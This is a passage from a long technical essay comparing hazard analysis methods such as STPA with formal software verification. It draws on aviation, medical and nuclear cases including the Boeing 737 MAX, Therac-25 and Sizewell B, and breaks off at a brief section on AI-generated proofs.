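Leveson developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) for accidents like this one. She explains in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that system safety engineers have long considered how components "operating without failure" can contribute to a hazard. STPA focuses on such cases. It treats accidents as control problems, and analysts use it to identify when each command in the system would be unsafe. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas set out the method's four steps in a 2018 handbook.

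**1. Define the purpose.** The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury. The hazards are that the aircraft is on the runway and cannot slow down in time (H1) and that the braking devices come out in flight (H2).

In the second step, the analysts model the control structure by drawing who or what controls what, and what information comes back. The crew command the braking devices through the interlock, the devices slow the aircraft, and the sensors report the state of the struts and wheels. The drawing also includes the airline, because its manual governs how fast the crew fly the approach, and the control tower, because it gives the crew wind information.

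**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the interlock's command to open the lock, they might write:

| Way of being unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The lock stays closed after the aircraft has landed | H1 |
| Given when dangerous | The lock opens in flight | H2 |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The lock opens nine seconds after the first wheels touch down | H1 |
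| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The lock closes again when the aircraft bounces, or stays open when the crew abandon the landing and climb away | H1 or H2 |

**4. Identify loss scenarios.** Analysts ask how each unsafe action could happen. The lock might open late because a sensor has failed, but also because the aircraft has touched down on one side, the wings are still carrying most of its weight, or the tyres are riding on water. Analysts would also ask why pilots might land too fast. Possible reasons include old wind reports and the extra speed the manual lets pilots add.

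The engineers can derive the missing requirement from the late opening: *after the first main wheels touch down, the braking devices must be available within one second, even if the other wheels are still in the air, the struts are lightly loaded or the tyres are aquaplaning.* The one-second figure is an example, and the engineers would have to replace it with one based on stopping distances. They would also have to decide which winds the requirement should cover, since the tailwind at Warsaw was over the limit.

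H2 produces a competing requirement, that no single failure may allow the devices to deploy in flight. No program could make the original interlock meet both requirements, because its sensors cannot distinguish a light touchdown on one side from flight. The designers would need different sensors, a different rule for combining their readings, or a crew override.

This exercise benefits from hindsight. Anyone who knows about Warsaw will write "the tyres are riding on water" in the fourth step, but we cannot know whether a team in the 1980s would have. STPA does at least make the team ask what happens if the lock opens late, even if nothing has failed. The same questions apply to an F-16 accident that Leveson describes, in which the computer raised the landing gear on the runway because a test pilot commanded it. Nobody had required the software to check for weight on the wheels.

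STPA gives no probabilities. A team that uses it alone will not notice that a sensor needs testing more often than every 1,000 hours, and cannot show that a design meets a numerical target.

### The billion-hour target

The figure of one in a billion comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours, according to the FAA's history of the target. They estimated that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, which suggested a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of that limit, one per billion hours.

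The target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA treats it as a guideline that supplements engineering judgement, and does not accept a calculated probability alone if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the target because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record is reasonable evidence for the whole approach, but it does not show that any particular calculation is accurate.

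Testing cannot show it either. A system that fails at a constant rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would need a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of surviving it. Solving e^(−λt) = 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ, or 3 billion hours, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 342 years for a thousand running continuously.

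In 1993 Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, asked in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* whether cleverer methods could avoid the problem. They took a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. A single test system that just met it would take over a million years on average to fail once. Even running 10,000 copies at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

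Engineers can also try to extrapolate from the rate at which they find bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six programs whose bugs earlier researchers had removed one by one. For the first program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across all six programs, finding the last such bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

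Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority result. If each version failed independently once in a million executions, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people find the same things difficult, so separate teams can make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, because versions failed together far more often than it predicted. Even with more reliable versions, testing could not show that joint failures were rare enough. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it, though the failure rate would be a hundred times the target.

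Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different argument. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. If the observer starts with no preference among failure rates, the probability that the system will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should therefore give the system only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. Strong prior evidence would improve the odds, but it would need to be nearly as strong as the conclusion it supports. In a separate paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

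Butler and Finelli describe an exception, a program that receives only one input a month. If each test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough. They add that real-time control systems rarely receive so few inputs; flight controls handle ten or more a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case. He thinks this is unlikely to be practical in every case, and so unlikely to become an explicit requirement in standards. Developers who only follow a standard might then miss an opportunity to reduce the risk.

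For hardware, engineers avoid the problem by measuring parts that fail often enough to observe and multiplying the results, as in the interlock's fault tree. The calculation then depends on showing that the parts fail independently. For software, Butler and Johnson (1993), in *Formal Methods for Life-Critical Software*, conclude that developers should stop trying to measure such low failure rates and concentrate on avoiding errors, using methods such as formal verification. But as Butler and Finelli acknowledge, experiments could not show that verified software reaches one failure in a billion hours either. The case for verification therefore has to rest on reasoning about what the proof covers.

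### Whether analysts agree

A hazard analysis depends on the people who do it, so different teams may get different answers. One of the better tests of this was the European ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002 and had seven teams analyse the same ammonia store. The teams largely agreed about which hazards were serious, but gave very different estimates of how often the same accident would happen. Taking probability into account when ranking the accidents could also lead to completely different conclusions from leaving it out. This suggests that a fault tree's list of causes deserves more confidence than its final number, at least where failure data are poor.

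Most studies comparing STPA with older methods are small. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, had 21 students apply fault trees, failure mode analysis and STPA to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA, but novices needed more time to apply it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had an interest in the outcome, since their group also developed software tools for STPA.

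Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues, who had invented neither method, published a less favourable comparison in 2019. They applied failure mode analysis and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results, though they found more hazards involving component failures with failure mode analysis and more involving software errors with STPA. This difference is roughly what one would expect from the design of the two methods, and it is a good argument for using both.

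These studies do not show that STPA makes systems safer. A longer list of requirements may contain more trivial items, or the same item several times, and students are a poor guide to what an experienced team would find. Inventors also often evaluate their own methods. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) reported significant practical problems in applying existing techniques to computers, adapted HAZOP for software, and tested his own version through case studies and industrial trials. Such trials can show that engineers can use a method, but a fair comparison would need independent teams and a system whose dangerous behaviour the organisers already knew.

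### Whether the list of hazards is complete

A critic who accepts these methods can still object that no analysis shows it has found every hazard. A model checker can visit every state of a model, but nobody has a list of everything that could happen on a runway. The FAA more or less concedes this by relying on "experienced engineering judgment" to complete the list of dangerous failures.

Defenders of structured methods reply that the list of losses is short, and that guidewords or STPA's four questions make a team consider every command in its drawing. This is an advantage over brainstorming, but the analysis is complete only relative to the drawing, much as a proof holds only under its assumptions about the environment. A team that left out the airline's manual would never ask about the speed the manual allows. Using several methods helps because they miss different hazards, though none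 will find a hazard that nobody on the team can imagine.

A more practical reply is to design for some of what the analysis missed. The FAA's principles include safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", and a crew override can help in a situation no one predicted. An override also adds a way to deploy the devices in flight, so it would need its own hazard analysis.

Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and using them to monitor the system after it enters service. For the A320, engineers could have recorded the highest touchdown speed at which they assumed the braking logic would work, then compared it with the speeds in each airline's manual.

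## Which errors cause software-related accidents

Formal proof can reveal that a program departs from its specification, and hazard analysis that the specification permits harm. If most accidents come from one kind of error, the method that finds that kind deserves most of the effort. Leveson and some leading formal methods researchers have concluded that requirements are the main problem, but the data support a weaker version of this claim.

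### The case against requirements

In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Leveson wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She said she had seen hundreds of these accidents in 40 years, and none involved programmers wrongly implementing requirements that were "correct, complete, and safe". She added that formal verification would not have prevented any of them. In 2023, she and John Thomas wrote in the same magazine that flawed requirements were the largest contributor to such accidents. They argued that stricter development rules do not prevent these flaws.

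Leveson and Thomas quote Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, who admitted at a 1996 workshop that he and his colleagues had been wrong ten years earlier to expect programmers to embrace formal methods as programs became larger and more critical. He said that nearly all of the many failures since then had come from poor requirements analysis or poor management. He added that the world "does not suffer significantly from the kind of problem" that their research was meant to solve.

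In the 2005 slides *Safety, Dependability, Fault Tolerance And Verification*, Rushby attributed 5% of the costs and 2% of the problems in airborne software to the later stages of software development. If that is right, even a perfect proof of every line of code would remove at most 2% of the problems. Rushby gave no source for the figures and did not define a "problem".

Hoare and Rushby were speaking against the interests of their own field, which makes them more credible. But none of these statements came with a list of cases that someone else could count again.

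### Errors found in testing

In 1993 Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published a study of 387 software errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. According to a summary of her paper, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced errors from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

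At the first stage of her analysis, about half of the safety-related faults (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were functions that existed but did not behave as required. The others were missing operations, wrong values in conditions and mistakes at interfaces. From this stage alone, many of the errors look like bad implementation. At the second stage, the main cause of all but the interface faults was that people had not recognised or understood the requirements. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

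In nearly half of the safety-related errors in recognising requirements, a requirement was missing, so a proof against the written specification could not have caught them. In many of the others, someone presumably misread an existing requirement, and a proof could have caught some of these errors. Lutz's study therefore supports Leveson's view of where errors begin, but gives less support to her view that verification would not have helped.

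The timing of the tests also affects the result. The errors Lutz studied surfaced during integration and system testing, after programmers had had a chance to find mistakes in their own modules. Lutz and Mikulski later noted in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* that few coding errors remained by then. They also cite a study by Leszak and colleagues of an earlier phase of another project, where implementation defects took up 75% of the effort.

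A spacecraft team reported a similar finding in an account published by NASA (2013). The team traced most of its 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors. Because this category combines requirements with design, the account does not show how many errors were in the requirements themselves.

### Errors found in service

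Three studies cover systems already in use. *Out of control* (2003), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, analyses incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the percentages from that study. Lutz and Mikulski classified the critical anomalies that operators reported on seven spacecraft after launch. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviews incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace.

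| Study | Sample | Requirements | Programming | Another large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 34 incidents | 44% inadequate specification | 15% design and implementation | 20% changes after commissioning |
| Lutz and Mikulski | 199 anomalies | About 7% new requirements for flight software | About 7% code fixes to flight software | 31% changes to procedures or documents |
| Prokop | 55 incidents | 40% missing code, including missing requirements | 18% programming errors | 16% wrong configuration data |

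The two 7% figures are estimates. The 44 fixes to flight software were split roughly equally among new requirements, design changes and code changes. Lutz and Mikulski don't break down the 45 fixes to ground software. Prokop's categories can overlap, and she describes several of them as subjective.

None of these studies attributes "virtually all" of its cases to requirements errors. In two of them, requirements errors outnumber programming errors by a ratio of between two and three to one. In the third, the most common remedy was to change what people did. Engineers often cannot repair a spacecraft's hardware after launch, so they change its software or operating procedures instead.

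Prokop classes three of the seven fatal incidents in her list as programming errors: the Therac-25 radiation machine, a Patriot missile battery that failed to intercept an incoming missile in 1991, and an infusion pump recorded in 2020. These three account for 33 of the 403 deaths, while the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes account for 346. Seven incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to accept that programming errors never matter.

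Each sample also reflects how it was selected. HSE aimed to raise awareness through case studies of preventable defects. Prokop's teams could include only incidents with credible documentation, and accident reports can cover software poorly. Leveson reviewed spacecraft accidents and found that, in several reports, investigators had implicated the software without examining how it was developed.

Product recalls provide larger samples, but many of the defects never hurt anyone. *Software Quality Lessons From Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn) covers 342 software-related failures that led to recalls, none of which caused a death or injury. Alemzadeh (2013) counted 1,210 computer-related recalls of medical devices, 22.9% of all recalls in the period, but the count included hardware and battery faults.

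### What counts as a requirement

In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop counts this as missing code. She asks whether someone should have written a requirement that calculations allow for the date line, but doubts that requirements are ever that detailed in practice. If such a requirement was missing, the bug is a requirements error. One could also say that the program violated an existing requirement to navigate correctly anywhere in the world, which would make the bug an implementation error.

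Leveson's claim depends heavily on what "complete" means. After almost any accident, an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prohibited what the software did. If its absence makes the requirements incomplete, very few accidents could be attributed purely to implementation errors. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski distinguish correcting requirements from adding new ones. They found that when anomalies in flight led engineers to change requirements, the old requirements had rarely been incorrect, and the engineers mostly added new ones to handle rare events or failing hardware.

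Verification can help even when requirements are incomplete. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its guidance software tried to convert a number too large for 16 bits. Leveson treats this as a problem of reuse, since the same software had been safe on Ariane 4, which flew a different trajectory, while Prokop classes it as a programming error. An analyser that checks for run-time errors would have rejected the conversion unless someone supplied an upper limit for the number. The engineers would probably have supplied Ariane 4's limit, and the proof would have succeeded. But the limit would then have been a written assumption, which the Ariane 5 team could have compared with the new trajectory.

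### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. It read that angle from a single sensor. In simplified form, the reasoning behind it had these parts:

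- Requirement: MCAS never puts the aircraft into a dive that the pilots cannot stop.
- Specification: when the sensed angle of attack is too high, MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees.
- First environment assumption: the sensed angle is close to the real one.
- Second environment assumption: if MCAS activates wrongly, the pilots recognise the problem and correct it in time.

In both accidents the sensor gave a false high reading. Pushing the nose down did not lower the reading, so when the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could activate again. In *Correctness by Construction*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, the software safety consultant Daniels (2020) wrote that the software did what its requirements specified. Daniels understood that Boeing had validated the requirement by applying 2.5 degrees of nose-down movement in a simulator and confirming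 that a pilot could counter it. Boeing did not appear to have simulated a failed sensor.

Daniels thought Boeing had failed to realise how much authority MCAS could have. In the same discussion, Ladkin (2020) replied that Boeing had known of the danger since 2016, and quoted a report by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General. Boeing's hazard assessment included an MCAS activation that continued until the pilot acted. Boeing classified this event as "hazardous" because it assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. If they took more than ten seconds, it would be "catastrophic". Boeing then lowered the classification to "major" because it considered a typical flight unlikely to be outside normal conditions.

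Ladkin thinks that without the lower classification, Boeing would have had to add a back-up for the sensor. The sensor's failure rate helps to explain why. Ladkin cites an average life of about 90,000 hours for these sensors on the Boeing 747, or roughly 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That is about 110 times the usual limit for a hazardous event, but close to the limit for a major one. The comparison is rough, because not every failed sensor reads too high.

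Like the Warsaw accident, the 737 MAX crashes support Leveson's point that software can meet its specification and still contribute to an accident. They also show that hazard analysis can fail even when it identifies the right event. Boeing's engineers had identified that event, but their assessment depended on how quickly surprised pilots would react.

### Therac-25 and the Boeing 787

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. By Prokop's count, four died. Leveson herself investigated the accidents with Clark Turner, and their 1993 account describes two programming errors:

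- The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator corrected the treatment from X-rays to electrons during that time, part of the program missed the change. The machine could then fire the intense beam meant for X-rays without the metal target that should have been in its path.
- A one-byte counter told the program whether to check the position of the equipment in the beam's path. The program added one to the counter on every pass, so it returned to zero every 256th time. Zero meant that no check was necessary. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the equipment in the wrong place.

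A developer could have stated the safety property in one line: the high-intensity beam is never on unless the target is in place. A model checker that covered the timing of the operator's edits would have had a good chance of finding the first error, and an attempt to prove the position check correct should have exposed the second. The developers produced very little software documentation, so Leveson can still say that this was not a case of complete requirements implemented wrongly. But her stronger claim, that verification would have prevented none of the accidents, is hard to defend here.

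Hazard analysis could have prevented the same deaths. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe. The manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. In its fault tree, the manufacturer left out programming errors and assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy. Keeping the hardware interlocks would have protected patients from both errors, and from others that nobody had found.

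Laboratory testing exposed an implementation fault in the Boeing 787 before it caused an accident. In 2015 the FAA warned that a counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, causing a unit to shut its generator down. If all four main units had started at the same time, the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to turn the power off periodically until Boeing had new software.

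The 248 days probably come from a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ hundredths, or 248.6 days. An ordinary flight test would never last that long, and four generators give no protection if identical software fails in all of them at once. Trying to prove the software free of run-time errors would have exposed the overflow, even if nobody had thought of an aircraft left switched on for eight months. Because nobody was hurt, the fault does not appear in any count of accidents.

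### Formal methods for requirements

Daniels agrees with Leveson that aviation needs better requirements. He knew of no airliner lost in passenger service because software implemented its requirements incorrectly, but he knew of several fatal accidents, including the one at Warsaw, in which software correctly implemented unsafe requirements. But he thinks formal methods can help engineers get the requirements right, as well as check the program. In 1993, Lutz recommended using formal specifications alongside ones in ordinary language, and Wallace and Kuhn also saw a need for formal specifications in medical devices. On SHOLIS, a British system for landing helicopters on ships, proofs about the specification exposed faults in the requirements.

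MCAS shows how this could work. Suppose an engineer tries to prove by induction that MCAS never moves the stabiliser more than 2.5 degrees from where the pilots first set it. The claim holds after one activation, but the induction fails because it need not hold after the next. If the pilots undo only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser ends up half a degree further nose-down after every cycle. The failed proof would lead the engineer to ask what limits the number of cycles. This requires only a small model, not the complete mathematical model of an aircraft whose absence Leveson considers a decisive obstacle. But the engineer must first think to include sensor failure in the model, and no proof could show that pilots react within four seconds.

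Leveson and Thomas also object that formal languages can make requirements worse. Pilots and mechanical engineers might recognize a dangerous requirement, but not if it is written in a language they cannot read. This is a serious problem for a project that replaces its ordinary documents with logic. Lutz's advice to use both kinds of specification largely avoids it, though someone then has to keep them consistent.

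Rushby expects program verification alone to have only a small effect on certification. He thinks formal methods could provide a foundation for a science of certification if they were used more broadly, to model a system's surroundings and the people in it.

### Where each method pays

Accident records include only the errors that existing checks missed. Airliner software goes through expensive reviews and tests against its requirements, which helps explain why the remaining accidents come mainly from errors in the requirements themselves. A low share of implementation errors may mean that the checks work, and is not a reason to drop them. But it suggests that an aircraft manufacturer with good software practices would gain more from studying failed sensors, pilot reactions and unusual landings than from checking the code again.

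Even in aviation, accidents have sometimes been narrowly avoided. Ladkin answered Daniels with three cases in which luck and piloting skill saved the aircraft, involving a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 in 2005 and two Qantas Airbus A330s in 2008. In one of the Qantas incidents, false sensor data made the aircraft pitch down, seriously injuring 12 people. Prokop classes that incident as missing code, so it was again partly a requirements problem.

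Proof is most valuable for errors that depend on rare timing or very long operation, because tests seldom reach them. It is also valuable where software has replaced a physical safeguard, as on the Therac-25. Proving the absence of run-time errors, as SPARK's developers recommend, is also useful because it doesn't require a complete list of hazards. Hazard analysis should come first when the danger lies in what a sensor measures, how people respond or how a component behaves in a new system.

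Design changes call for both formal verification and safety engineering. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of movement and later raised the limit to 2.5. According to the Inspector General, Boeing did not send the revised documents to FAA certification engineers because the rules did not require it. Verifying the code against the new limit would have been easy, but someone also had to check whether the original assumptions about pilots still held.

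## Why the two fields stayed apart

Raising the limit on MCAS safely would have required people who could check code and people who could question assumptions about pilots. Few engineers are trained to do both. The usual explanations for the split are that the two fields study different things, standards assign them different tasks, universities teach them separately, nobody has shown convincingly that proof makes systems safer, and proof costs too much. Each explanation is partly right, but the fields were never completely separate.

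### Where the fields met

SAFECOMP, a European conference on computer safety that began in 1979, has published work from both fields for decades. Leveson led the development of one of the best-known formal specifications in aviation before she wrote that verification would have prevented none of the software accidents she had seen.

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes how TCAS II came to have a formal description of its requirements. TCAS II warns airline pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. An industry committee had set out its logic in 7,000 lines of pseudocode, a notation halfway between English and a programming language. Boeing then found an error using its simulator and recommended an independent check of the requirements. The committee concluded that it needed a formal description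 that people could understand. Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, started work in June 1990, and by January 1991 the committee had adopted the group's approach and dropped a parallel effort to write the requirements in English.

The group described the logic as a state machine, with tables giving the conditions for each transition. Leveson wanted a formal model because she thought safety analysis required one. Engineers with no training in formal methods reviewed and changed the tables, and the work exposed errors in the pseudocode. But the group had not proved anything by 1992. Its only tools were a typesetting program and version-control software, though it planned to try model checkers and theorem provers later.

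French railway engineers did use proof. Craigen and colleagues included SACEM, a French signalling system, among their 12 cases. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had worked on formal specification at Oxford, returned to France and created the B method, in which developers refine a specification into a program and prove each step. Engineers used B for the safety-critical software of Paris's driverless Line 14, which opened in 1998. Proof was probably easier to apply to railways than to aviation. The worst railway hazard is two trains on the same stretch of track, and a signalling program already records which stretches are occupied, so engineers can state the absence of that hazard almost directly as a property of the program.

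### Programs and whole systems

Heimdahl (2007), who had worked with Leveson on the TCAS specification, points out in *Safety and Software Intensive Systems* that software stores no energy and is not poisonous, so it can hurt people only through the system it belongs to. In his account, engineers should find the hazards of the whole system, work out what each component must do to control them, and pass the software's requirements to the programmers, who treat them like any other important requirements. He admits that this is an oversimplification, because software flaws are design mistakes and developers still struggle to avoid them.

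Formal verification and safety engineering study different aspects of a system, which explains why they are separate fields but not why they exchange so little. Aerodynamicists and structural engineers also study different aspects of a wing, yet they talk constantly because each group's results change the other's problem. Verification researchers and safety engineers should talk as much, because safety engineers can supply the properties to prove and check the assumptions a proof makes about the environment.

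### How aviation standards divide the work

In civil aviation, the exchange goes through documents. Two guides from SAE International, an engineering society, cover the aircraft and its systems: ARP4754 describes how to develop them and ARP4761 how to assess their safety. DO-178, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software. For the interlock, the process would run roughly like this:

1. Engineers list what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft. For the function "slow the aircraft on the runway", the list includes reverse thrust in flight.
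2. They use fault trees to derive requirements for each system, such as "no single failure may allow the reversers to deploy in flight".
3. They assign some requirements to software, such as "the devices may deploy only when *sensed ground* is true". They also give the software a level from A to E, where A means that an error could contribute to a catastrophe.
4. The software developers follow DO-178 to show that the program meets its requirements. Higher levels demand more evidence.
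5. The safety engineers check the finished system against the requirements from the second step.

This arrangement lets thousands of people work on one aircraft, but it also lets the software developers finish their task without asking whether *sensed ground* is a good sign that the aircraft has landed. Heimdahl also objects that under DO-178B, the version in force when he wrote, assessors accepted software if the developers had carried out the required activities and produced the right documents. Nobody had to show directly that the software met its safety requirements. DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011, with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, but kept the division between system and software.

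The standards do require software developers to report back to the safety engineers when they add a requirement that does not follow from those they received. This would catch a programmer's decision to ignore wheel speeds below some threshold. It would not have helped with the interlock's main weakness, because the rule about *sensed ground* would have come from the system engineers.

The standards probably did not create the separation. SAE published its two guides in 1996, 27 years after both Hoare's axioms and the first MIL-STD-882, and by then the fields had long had their own methods and experts. The standards seem more likely to have made an existing separation official. After that, a company had little reason to pay for contact between the fields when no assessor would ask about it. Def Stan 00-55, a British defence standard of the 1990s, was an attempt to require both proof and hazard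 analysis.

The division is also less clear in practice than in theory. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) mentions earlier interviews with seven safety practitioners, who complained that the boundary between system-level and software-level work was unclear.

### Training and careers

Heimdahl mainly blames education. In the United States, he writes, accreditation requirements leave no room for software engineering in engineering degrees, while computer science graduates are generally unaware of basic safety techniques. He describes a company that made a laser for eye surgery and learned that it needed an emergency stop in case the software malfunctioned. Its engineers wired the stop button into the computer, so a malfunction could disable the button too. He knew of no data on how common such misunderstandings are, and says that his anecdotes "will have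 to do".

Employers can make up for some of this if they train enough people together. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) compares two IBM laboratories that used the same course in VDM, the specification notation Haigh later learned at Manchester. The German laboratory sent its programmers in project groups, and each group spent the third week writing a formal description of its own product. The British laboratory, at Hursley, let individuals enrol as they liked and never had enough trained people in one place.

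Hursley later worked with Oxford University on CICS, a program that banks and shops used to process transactions. They specified parts of it in a notation called Z, and found more of the errors early and fewer errors overall. The partnership won a national award in 1992. When some of those involved met again in 2011, they found little trace of Z at Hursley. Jones and Thomas report that supporters had moved to other jobs and less sympathetic managers had taken over. CICS was not safety-critical, so this case involves only formal methods. But if the departure of a few people can undo a success within one company, cooperation between two professions with separate degrees is probably at least as fragile.

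There is much less evidence about funding and publication. Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London writes in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that formal methods researchers are often unwilling or unable to do the engineering needed to apply a technique to real code. This is one researcher's impression, but it fits the common complaint that universities reward new theory over finished tools. Work that combines the two fields has sometimes found funding easily. Leveson got the TCAS work after asking an FAA specialist whether he knew of a real application she could try her ideas on, and the FAA's TCAS office paid for it.

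### Evidence that proof improves safety

A safety engineer might reasonably ask for evidence before learning a difficult method. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) concluded from the literature that strong evidence for the efficacy of formal methods in practice was still scarce. Most of the evidence was anecdotal or came from laboratory work, and there were few comparisons between projects that used formal methods and projects that did not. The paper found safety research no better, citing other researchers' review of one conference series in which about 86% of the papers did not give enough guidance to reproduce the results.

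Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed safety practitioners online from July to September 2017 and received 124 responses, 93 of them complete. Only 58 people felt able to rate the positive impact of formal methods on safety, and that low number may be more revealing than their median answer, "medium". The options ranged from "high" to "no impact", so nobody could say that formal methods did harm. The answers are also opinions, as Gleirscher and Nyokabi acknowledge.

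Weak evidence for formal methods does not convincingly explain the split by itself, because safety engineers have adopted their own methods on weak evidence too. HAZOP spread through the chemical industry, and STPA is now spreading, without large controlled trials. In the same survey, practitioners said that the most valuable sources for safety decisions were expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports. People who decide this way will adopt a method that a trusted colleague has used on a similar system. Outside a handful of companies and industries, few safety engineers had a colleague who had used formal methods, and that probably mattered more than the lack of statistical evidence.

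### Cost and skill

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports the largest survey on obstacles to formal methods. The survey drew 216 responses between August 2017 and March 2019 from researchers and professionals, mainly in Europe and North America. Half of the respondents had used formal methods in practice as engineers or consultants, and 72% had used them in universities. They considered scalability to large and varied systems the toughest obstacle, followed by skills and education. Keeping proofs up to date as a system changes worried them least.

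Most respondents were nevertheless interested in formal methods, and more wanted to use them in industry than had done so. Private interest motivated them most, and regulators only slightly. Gleirscher and Marmsoler attributed the regulators' small influence to standards that did not require formal methods even for the most critical systems. This supports the view that standards helped keep the fields apart.

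The sample limits what we can conclude from the survey. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1–2% of the people they reached replied, and they recruited through channels where formal methods users were easy to find. As a result, 180 of the 216 respondents had already applied formal methods in some industry. The survey is a good guide to what frustrates people who like the methods, but it provides little evidence about safety engineers who never considered them. Gleirscher also co-wrote the safety survey and the literature review, so the three sources do not independently confirm one another. But Britain's National Physical Laboratory had reached nearly the same conclusions from a survey in the early 1990s, except that its report did not mention scalability.

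Cost is a good explanation for why so few projects include proofs, but a weaker one for why people in the two fields rarely talk, because much of the benefit of talking comes before any proof. The TCAS specification, for example, needed no prover, and pilots and engineers could read it.

### Late proof at Sizewell B

The cost of formal verification also depends on when it starts. Sizewell B was the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down if conditions become dangerous. Westinghouse had already written the software, about 100,000 lines, from two informal specification documents when the British nuclear regulator decided that the software needed formal verification.

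Jones and Thomas describe how a team in Britain translated both documents into mathematics by hand and wrote a program to convert the code into a form that MALPAS, an analysis tool, could read. The components had no formal specifications, so the team had to work out their preconditions and postconditions from the code, a method that makes it easier to copy a mistake from the program into the specification. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993. The team grew to more than 80 people, and the project cost £7 million, or about £70 per line of code, for only a partial verification.

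In a later review, the reactor's operator, Nuclear Electric, attributed the high cost largely to the manual translation and recommended planning for such checks during design. Jones and Thomas conclude that separating developers from formalists is damaging and that verification at the end is slow and difficult. Nobody knows what an early proof would have cost, so the saving is a matter of judgement. The £7 million was also small compared with the power station's cost of about £2 billion. A safety regulator insisted on the proof, which is evidence that safety people were not simply uninterested in it.

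### AI-written proofs

For most of the fields' history, people had to write proofs by hand, but this is changing quickly. As recently as March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed that two general-purpose language models failed to prove an example theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of feedback from the prover.

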